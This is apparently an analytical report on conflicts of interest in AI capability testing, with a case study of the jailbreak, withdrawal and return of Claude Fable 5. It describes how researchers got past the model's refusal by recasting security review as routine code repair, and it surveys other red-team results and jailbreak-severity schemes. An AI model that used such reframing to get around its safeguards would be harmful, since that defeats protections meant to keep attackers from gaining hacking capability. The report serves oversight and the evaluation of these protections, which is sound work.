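| After the April 7 announcement | Anthropic names both as Glasswing partners | +6.2% | almost +5% |
| April 9 | Investors worry again about what Mythos can do | −7.5% | −3.9% |
| May, whole month | Investors favour companies they expect to gain from AI | +64% | +57% |

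Fear of attackers does not always lift the shares of companies that sell protection. After the March news, investors treated a better hacking model as a threat to these companies because it might do some of their work. By June, Advisor Perspectives (2026) described a shift from fear of disruption to enthusiasm for AI "winners". In August, both companies' shares reached record highs after a week in which AI agents dominated the Black Hat security conference, according to The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning*.

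These moves suggest that the financial stakes are large. If a company were worth $100 billion, a 6% rise would add $6 billion, far more than anyone is likely to pay for a test of a model. Being named as a partner also appears to be valuable, so a company has a reason to want to be named again.

The moves are a less reliable measure of what any one piece of news was worth. The whole market rose on April 9, which makes a cause specific to software and security more likely. But the explanation still comes from journalists and analysts interpreting the day's trading. Investors can also react to news that isn't very new. On the day of the March fall, the bank Berenberg said the functions under discussion were "not new in principle", according to Hargreaves Lansdown.

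Share prices can't show whether a partner was honest. CrowdStrike's shares rose after Anthropic had published the company's praise for Mythos Preview in its announcement. Investors would have read the same statement, and presumably bought the same shares, whether or not CrowdStrike's staff believed it. Checking whether the praise was accurate requires examining the model.

### The arithmetic of a testing fee

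A contracted tester's incentive is easier to put into numbers. The following example is invented, and so are all its figures.

A firm has found that a model is more dangerous than the developer hoped. It can write a harsh report that says so plainly, or a soft one that blurs the finding. It expects six more contracts from the developer at $500,000 each, or $3 million in total. The harsh report raises its chance of losing all six by 20 percentage points, which has an expected cost of:

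0.20 × $3,000,000 = $600,000

The soft report carries a 5% chance that someone later exposes it, which would cost the firm $5 million in other business:

0.05 × $5,000,000 = $250,000

On average, the firm is $350,000 better off with the soft report. It has this incentive as long as it suspects that bad news would make the next contract less likely, even if the developer never threatens anyone.

The answer depends on numbers that outsiders can't see. If the chance of exposure were above 12%, or if the harsh report raised the risk of losing the contracts by less than about eight points, the firm would expect to earn more by reporting honestly. Someone who knows only that the developer paid for the test can tell that the firm faced a temptation, but not how strong it was or whether the firm gave in.

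If an outside body assigned the testing firm and paid it a fixed fee, the developer's displeasure would no longer affect the firm's future work. A candid report would no longer cost the firm $600,000, but a soft one would still cost it $250,000, so the firm would do better by reporting accurately. This would hold even if the separation were imperfect. If the developer could still lobby against the firm and raise its risk of losing work by five percentage points, a harsh report would cost the firm $150,000, which is still less than $250,000.

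Changing who pays would achieve much less if the developer still chose its tester. Even if the developer paid into a common fund, the firm would have the same $3 million of future work to lose.

The example assumes that the developer wants a lenient report. If the developer wanted an alarming capability score, perhaps to justify a restricted access programme, then by the same arithmetic the firm would profit from exaggerating.

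### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested a very similar mechanism on factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new terms:

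- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

The remaining plants carried on as before, paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. This was less than the estimated cost of doing the work, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

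Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of both groups to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants.

| | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

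"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that suits an auditor who wants to pass a plant without attracting attention. Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did.

Some firms worked under both the old and new terms at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm with itself to test whether the new terms had simply attracted more honest auditors. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants assigned to it than at plants that had chosen it. The same people with the same equipment evidently reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check.

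The more truthful audits also reduced average plant pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Checks alone would be weak if a reputation for leniency still won auditors business, and with a higher fee alone, plants could still pay auditors on the side.

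Under Gujarat's old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. These strict-looking rules achieved little while plants hired their own auditors. In 2015, the state began assigning auditors at random statewide. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

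The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. A plant's operator wants a number below a legal limit, and an engineer can repeat the measurement days later. A developer's wishes are less predictable, and an AI tester can shade a result without inventing anything, for example by giving a model a small budget or leaving an awkward qualification out of the summary, which would be harder to catch. But nothing suggests that AI testers are as careless as auditors who sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. The comparison of each firm with itself does seem relevant, because it shows how much the terms of hiring can affect an expert's report.

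### Credit ratings and tests of security products

Credit ratings are a closer match in that they also depend on expert judgement. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower (the "issuer") often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

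That is what the fee example would predict. But these companies were not assigned at random, so the ones that bring an agency the most business may also be harder to rate for other reasons. Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, avoids part of this problem by comparing two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored complex debt products after issue judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency seems to have had the expertise to do better, so a simple lack of skill is a less convincing explanation.

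Security companies know this problem from having their own products tested by outside organisations. One of the best-known tests comes from MITRE, a US nonprofit that simulates the methods of real hacking groups and records what each product detects. Participation is voluntary. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) describes the test as effectively open-book, because MITRE announces in advance which hackers it will imitate and vendors can adjust their products during the test.

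In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity to its ATT&CK evaluation to make it more realistic. According to Techzine, some vendors responded by turning all kinds of noise into alerts, a setting that would have overwhelmed a real security team. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition. MITRE doesn't rank the vendors, but SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reported that several advertised 100% rates again the following year.

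Microsoft was still advertising its MITRE result in December 2024, but it withdrew from the 2025 test in June, and Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). The number of participants fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. In 2024, two-thirds of participants detected less than half of what MITRE tested. In 2025, participants detected close to 100% on average, and Techzine pointed out that the weaker ones had left.

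Palo Alto Networks left even though it had reported scoring 100% on one measure in the two previous rounds. A company with a perfect score has little to gain from another test and could do worse, but that may not have been why it left. All three companies said they wanted to concentrate on their products. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that the test took a lot of staff time and that MITRE may have made the 2025 round too hard. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, thought the tests had become "vendor theater".

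Palo Alto Networks still takes part in some outside testing. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the company and CrowdStrike had joined a new programme from the British company SE Labs. SE Labs expects to publish in January 2027, after analysts from Forrester and Gartner have examined the evidence.

AI developers also choose many of their outside tests. A developer may improve its published results by dropping an unflattering test, without changing its models. Readers should check which tests have disappeared since the last system card. Developers sometimes have an innocent reason for dropping a test, as when OpenAI retired challenges that had become too easy.

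A company that objects to a test of its product may be right. In 2016, CrowdStrike hired the testing firm NSS Labs to examine its Falcon product privately, then ended the arrangement over concerns about quality. NSS Labs had flagged legitimate applications such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*. NSS Labs bought the software through a reseller and tested it anyway. CrowdStrike went to court to stop the review and lost, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017).

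In a settlement two years later, NSS Labs retracted the results and apologised. According to TechTarget, it admitted that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the product's protections. An apology made in a settlement isn't an independent finding, but the admission is specific and damaging to NSS Labs. CrowdStrike seems to have been right about the review, though it also had an obvious interest in suppressing it.

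In a separate lawsuit, NSS Labs made the opposite accusation, that security vendors had conspired over testing rules that would give them advance notice of how a tester would examine their products. TechTarget reported that a judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market. The ruling doesn't settle whether advance notice makes a test too easy.

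### Scarce expertise, reputation and disclosure

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that few people can do this work. Someone who can judge whether a model's browser exploit is real has probably worked for a security company, and may well still work for one. Even MITRE, with about 1,000 people in its cybersecurity practice, has only 12 to 15 working on its product evaluations. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would leave developers with fewer tests, and probably worse ones.

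This is a good reason to keep using commercial firms, but a weaker reason to let developers choose them. Gujarat got much more accurate reports from the auditors it already had. Scarcity makes Gujarat's random assignment harder to copy, because the state had dozens of audit firms. Random assignment among two or three AI testers would be a much weaker protection, since each tester would soon be assigned to the same developer again, perhaps while bidding for other work.

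A second reply is that a tester depends on its reputation. Irregular sells to several developers and works with the UK government, which presumably wants accurate results more than flattering ones. If one customer caught it slanting a report, the others would have reason to leave. In the fee example, a potential loss of $13 million instead of $5 million would make honesty the better choice, even at a 5% chance of exposure.

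How far this holds depends on what the firm is known for and who hires it. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor in Gujarat could benefit from a reputation for leniency, because plants wanted lenient auditors. AI developers have better reasons than those plants to want the truth, since a model that unexpectedly helps criminals would seriously harm them. But they may be less eager to have it published just before a launch.

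Reputation also works only if someone is likely to discover the error. The Gujarat data weakly support this. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at plants outside the new scheme, perhaps because they had come to expect checks there too. The researchers treat this finding as tentative. For AI tests, the nearest equivalent to the engineers' checks is a second organisation testing the same model. If a firm keeps its challenges private and nobody else runs them, an overly lenient result could go unnoticed for a long time.

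Customers may not punish failure severely. OpenAI published Irregular's tests of Astra in September 2026, weeks after the public learned that models had attacked real organisations from Irregular's test environments. That was a failure of containment, which a customer might forgive more easily than a misleading report. Or OpenAI may have had few other firms to choose from, in which case the shortage of expertise weakens the argument from reputation.

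Disclosure is the easiest remedy that defenders propose, and it helps. A reader who knows that CrowdStrike sells a service for AI-discovered flaws can look harder for evidence behind its warnings. But readers can't adjust for an interest if they can't tell which way it would bias a report. For instance, discounting every alarming claim by a security vendor would have been a mistake with the flaws in Mozilla's Firefox, which were real.

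Gujarat also shows that everyone can know about a conflict of interest without much being done about it. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew who paid, and all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator mostly responded by skimming the reports. Because it was sceptical, it wasn't misled by false readings, but it still didn't know how much the plants were polluting until someone measured it properly.

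Publishing the test conditions and detailed results helps more than disclosing the payment alone. Another expert can then check whether the tester cut corners, so it matters less whether the tester had a financial reason to do so.

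## A worked case: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market after researchers at Amazon got past part of its safeguards. More than a hundred security professionals publicly objected, although almost none of them had read Amazon's report. The model returned 19 days later with a stricter classifier.

### From release to withdrawal and back

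On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden hacking tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed.

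Amazon's researchers found a workaround within about two days. When Fable refused to review flawed code for security problems, they presented the same task as an ordinary repair and turned the results into test scripts by hand.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

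At 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that in effect barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. US rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

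Lutnick apparently intended this. The AI commentator Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant "we can't have the model out". Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

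### Amazon's report

Amazon tested the released product and reported that a user could get Fable to do something its safeguards were supposed to stop. That result doesn't establish how much an attacker would gain.

It isn't clear why Amazon ran the test. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for it. Zvi collected several incompatible explanations. A source told WIRED that Amazon routinely tests Fable because the model runs on its systems, while an anonymous source told Zvi that the White House had approached Amazon. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broad concerns about frontier models rather than a problem specific to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised both.

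How surprising the result was depends on why Amazon ran the test. If officials asked whether Amazon could get any information useful for an attack out of Fable, the answer was almost certain to be yes, because Anthropic itself expected narrow jailbreaks. A finding from routine testing would be somewhat more informative, though interpreting it would still require knowing how many attempts had failed.

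Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to its models through Amazon's cloud service and used Mythos as a Glasswing partner. All three gave it reasons to want Fable to stay on sale, so it is hard to dismiss the report as marketing. Amazon also competes with Anthropic and sells to the government, but pursuing either interest through a ban on Anthropic's flagship product would put its own investment at risk. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected the call to lead to a ban.

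A company can report a flaw in a product's safeguards and still think the product should be on sale. Amazon's public view of the model was much calmer than the government's reaction. Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model offered stronger reasoning "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities".

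Far less is public about the other five companies. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that they and Amazon had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Nobody has named the five companies or published their results, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The report therefore can't be counted as six independent confirmations.

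### Katie Moussouris's review

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She described its contents but no tests of her own, so her account is more reliable on what Amazon did than on what the same technique might achieve against harder targets.

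Moussouris thought the behaviour was exactly what defenders need, since they must be able to ask a model to repair code and check that the repair works. She concluded that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defence. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* why it could also help an attacker. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so someone with a copy of another company's code could use the repair to locate the weakness.

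Moussouris described the technique in two ways. In her post, she wrote of this kind of work, "That is not a guardrail bypass." But she told TechCrunch, in remarks repeated in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, that the method was "a guardrail bypass technique" and that models without Fable's guardrails often don't need one. The two statements can be reconciled. Fable refused a request and then did much the same work under another description, so the researchers did get around a safeguard, but Moussouris objects that the safeguard shouldn't have covered that work.

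Her post also mentions no exploit code, only scripts for testing patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later disclosed that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on such "proofs of concept", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The scripts and the exploit code may be the same thing, because a script that checks a repair may have to trigger the original fault. If so, Moussouris chose the mildest description of the output that reportedly worried Amazon most.

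Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic did choose her, and her company benefits when AI finds more flaws, because its customers then have more to manage. She had also spent years negotiating to exempt defensive work from international export controls, so her opposition to this order was predictable, but that experience also makes her worth listening to on how such controls go wrong. She sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising.

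### The open letter

On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now runs product development at the security startup Corridor, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 within days. When SC Media counted 126 signatories, they included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

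The number of signatures shows how widely the profession objected but adds little to the evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's paper. Axios reported that Stamos had at least spoken with the technical staffs involved.

The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". It said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all do the kind of code review Amazon had obtained from Fable. People who use these models at work are well placed to make that comparison.

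The broader claim, that the whole class of models is not unusual, has less support. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. Anthropic called Mythos 5 more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

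Anthropic and the signatories therefore defended Fable on different grounds. The signatories argued in their letter that the underlying model was not special, while Anthropic argued that it was, but that Fable's safeguards kept users from reaching the capabilities that made it so. On Anthropic's argument, a flaw in the safeguards could matter a great deal, depending on which capabilities it exposed.

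Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other". One tension is that if other models are about as good, defenders shouldn't suffer much from losing Fable and Mythos for a few weeks. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, criticised some signatories for playing down a model they had earlier presented as a threat.

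Many signatories worked for companies that sell security products or write a lot of software, and such companies generally want access to the best models. Before June, some of them also had reason to stress how dangerous those models were. These interests explain the change of emphasis fairly well, but the narrower claim about code review could still be right.

### CAISI and other testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the evaluator best placed to settle the dispute between Anthropic and the government. It tested both the original and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Their reported agreement is striking because it covers the safeguards Amazon had bypassed and comes from within the department that issued the order.

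CAISI's view has reached the public only through Anthropic, though, and Anthropic's sentence does not give the number of attempts, list any jailbreaks found or compare Fable with other models. CAISI may not have chosen to withhold these details. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that officials had told CAISI, shortly before Fable's release, to stop publishing its evaluations. Strong safeguards can also have a weakness, so CAISI's verdict would be compatible with Amazon's finding even if it were fully documented.

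AISI's earlier result was less favorable to Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Fable 5 system card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. AISI then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak may still be correct if AISI's was narrower, but someone who read only that statement would be unlikely to guess how quickly AISI had made progress.

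The security firm Intrinsec also attacked Fable. It failed every time it tried to obtain malware or exploits, but it did get convincing phishing messages and ransom notes. Intrinsec concluded that banning the model abroad seemed excessive. Amazon's exploit demonstration shows that users could extract more than Intrinsec did, and whether the ban was excessive depends on much more than either firm tested.

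### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison it ran after the ban. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report to find out whether Fable had done anything they couldn't.

Anthropic reported that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, its own Opus 4.8 and other weaker models all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and the eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If Haiku could do it, the demonstration was probably easy to reproduce, and withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

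Anthropic made the comparison while its own product was off the market. It did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the models' answers, and Amazon's test code is not public either, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly. Moussouris gave it some support when she told TechCrunch that other models could find the bugs used in the paper. Her account also suggests that Amazon had given the same tasks to an Opus model, so Amazon's report may contain part of the comparison.

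Even if every detail is right, the comparison shows only that every model could handle the flaws in Amazon's report, some of which the researchers had planted. It can't show which model is strongest, or what Fable would have done with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case within its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. That description fits the repairs reasonably well but the exploit demonstration less well. In its fuller account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it intends to block, and says it blocks automatic generation of exploits. So the safeguards seem to have let through one thing they were designed to stop, although the user could have got it elsewhere.

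### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's argument. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the government asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks could not understand how Anthropic could call such a jailbreak minor when it had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. He added, in a passage quoted by New Kerala (2026), "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG believe."

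One reasonable argument is that if the underlying model is exceptionally dangerous, the safeguards are the public's main protection, and a demonstration on easy flaws might be an early sign of a much larger failure. Zvi, who thought the government was badly wrong, illustrated this objection with a bear that has left its cage and eaten two flowers, where the escape matters more than the damage so far. Officials also had to decide within hours about a model that had just gone on general release.

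The crux is whether the technique gave access to what makes Mythos unusual. Officials told Fox Business that it did, while Anthropic, Moussouris and Stamos said that Amazon's finding showed nothing of the kind. Zvi proposed an experiment that could settle the matter:

- Take real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
- Ask people who don't know where the flaw is to attack the software with Fable, using Amazon's technique.
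- Have others try with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compare the results.

If the Fable users did much better, the government's fear was justified. Neither side has published such a test, so the available evidence doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The government has otherwise kept almost all of its evidence private. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had not released the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the order. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of those who prepared them. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether the department had held every model to the same standard.

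The order was also broader than the jailbreak could justify. It covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted users, so a bypass of Fable's safeguards showed nothing new about it. Officials were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China, though Anthropic withdrew that access at the government's request. The National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

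The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a demand to remove the model, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that the problem was "not a real issue". Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic might have been willing to fix the problem but not to take the model down for something it thought trivial.

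### Politics on both sides

The dispute followed months of hostility. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation through "fear-mongering". The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or carry out domestic mass surveillance. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as saying that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. The letter's signatories pointed out that OpenAI offered similar abilities and faced no such controls.

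A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented the praise she received from Chris Krebs, a former government cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired.

Moussouris's politics might help explain her strong words about the order, but they are a poor reason to doubt her description of the report. Amazon and the government could both have corrected that description, and Zvi had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken about the report's contents. Anthropic could have made the review more persuasive by sending the report to several experts, including some the administration trusted.

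The dispute also ended without a technical verdict. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he offered no findings about the jailbreak. Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to go public, which an open conflict with the government could have interfered with.

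### How severe was the jailbreak?

When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's fuller draft turns them into a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. The table applies the criteria to what is public about Amazon's finding.

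| Criterion | How the draft scores it | Amazon's finding | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Lowest if existing tools can do the same; highest if it greatly helps experts to do severe harm | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Whether the technique works on flaws that other models can't find |
| Breadth | Zero if it works on a single flaw; higher for more targets and tasks | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws | Whether it works on large, real programs or gives more than one exploit |
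| Ease of weaponisation | Higher if the jailbreak needs few attempts and little skill with AI | Mixed: a simple request followed by several manual steps | How long the work took and how often it failed |
| Discoverability | Full marks if public or very easy to find | High: the press printed the wording within days | Whether anyone else had found it first |

The draft adds up the four scores unless capability gain is zero, in which case the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The result therefore depends on Anthropic's unpublished comparison. If the technique gave attackers even a small advantage, the other three criteria would count, and at least one of them would score high.

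Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor may raise a jailbreak's final level but not lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris meant to reassure people when she said the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, but under the draft this would be a reason to treat a jailbreak as more serious. It isn't clear whether the rule could raise a finding above CJS-0 if the jailbreak provided no capability gain.

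Measuring gain against existing tools makes sense, because a safeguard achieves little if the attacker can simply use another product. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. However, a jailbreak also becomes less severe by this measure whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models to justify a lower severity score.

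Anthropic also drew up these criteria after the dispute, and had an obvious interest in how they would classify the jailbreak at issue. Four days before Anthropic published its criteria, CNAS had published a similar scheme. Both cover how widely a jailbreak works, how easily others could reproduce it and how dangerous the resulting material is. The CNAS scheme adds "depth", which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long autonomous task. Amazon's technique needed manual steps, so it would probably score low on depth. CNAS still considered the severity unresolved, and wanted the government to reproduce such attacks and test them on other companies' models before choosing a response.

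Anthropic has since used severity terms in its own reporting. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had not found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This assurance is narrow, because critical is the highest level on the scale and a less severe jailbreak could still be serious.

### The new classifier and its cost

To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases Fable may still give information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

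However, an attacker can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic relies on other safeguards here, such as searching past use for patterns of abuse. The figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and someone might find another wording that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said by how much. Fable was already unusually strict because Anthropic had given it a larger safety margin than any earlier model. According to the open letter, security staff had joked about its refusals on launch day.

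Even a low error rate could affect many honest users, because they far outnumber attackers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that the classifier catches nearly all of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The classifier would then interrupt about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stopped.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this was the harm she had predicted. Coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic blocked the reported technique but made defenders' work harder in doing so.

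How much the classifier hinders defenders depends on how much better Fable is than Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when the classifier intervenes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify every flaw in Amazon's report. For flaws that easy, being sent to Opus makes little difference to defenders or attackers. On harder problems, where Fable is better, the classifier could hinder both. Those effects can't be compared yet because Anthropic hasn't published how often the classifier interrupts legitimate work on difficult code or how much worse Opus does when it takes over.

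## Scoring the firms' past judgements of AI capability

Neither side in the Fable dispute has published the experiment that could show who was right. But many older judgements by security firms can now be checked against later events, and a firm's record gives some indication of how far to trust its next judgement.

### How to score a claim

Before looking up what happened, a scorer should record what the firm claimed, when, on what evidence, and what it stood to gain. Anyone who already knows the outcome will be tempted to read the claim generously or harshly. The date matters because a statement about what models can't do may be true when the firm makes it and false three months later.

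Some claims are too vague to score. No test result would contradict CrowdStrike's April statement that AI capabilities "compound" when combined with what the company sells. In May, Palo Alto Networks forecast that attackers would gain broad access to Mythos-like capabilities within three to five months. That deadline passed in October, but the forecast didn't define broad access, so readers could disagree about whether the general release of GPT-6 Astra in September fulfilled it, given Astra's safeguards.

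Other claims are too recent to score. In April 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected open-source and Chinese developers to replicate Mythos's hacking ability within six to 12 months. That forecast can't be proven wrong before April 2027. The source of a speaker's evidence also matters. The same newsletter corrected an item about the security executive Andrew Rubin, whose analysis of Mythos came from conversations with industry peers and not from using the model.

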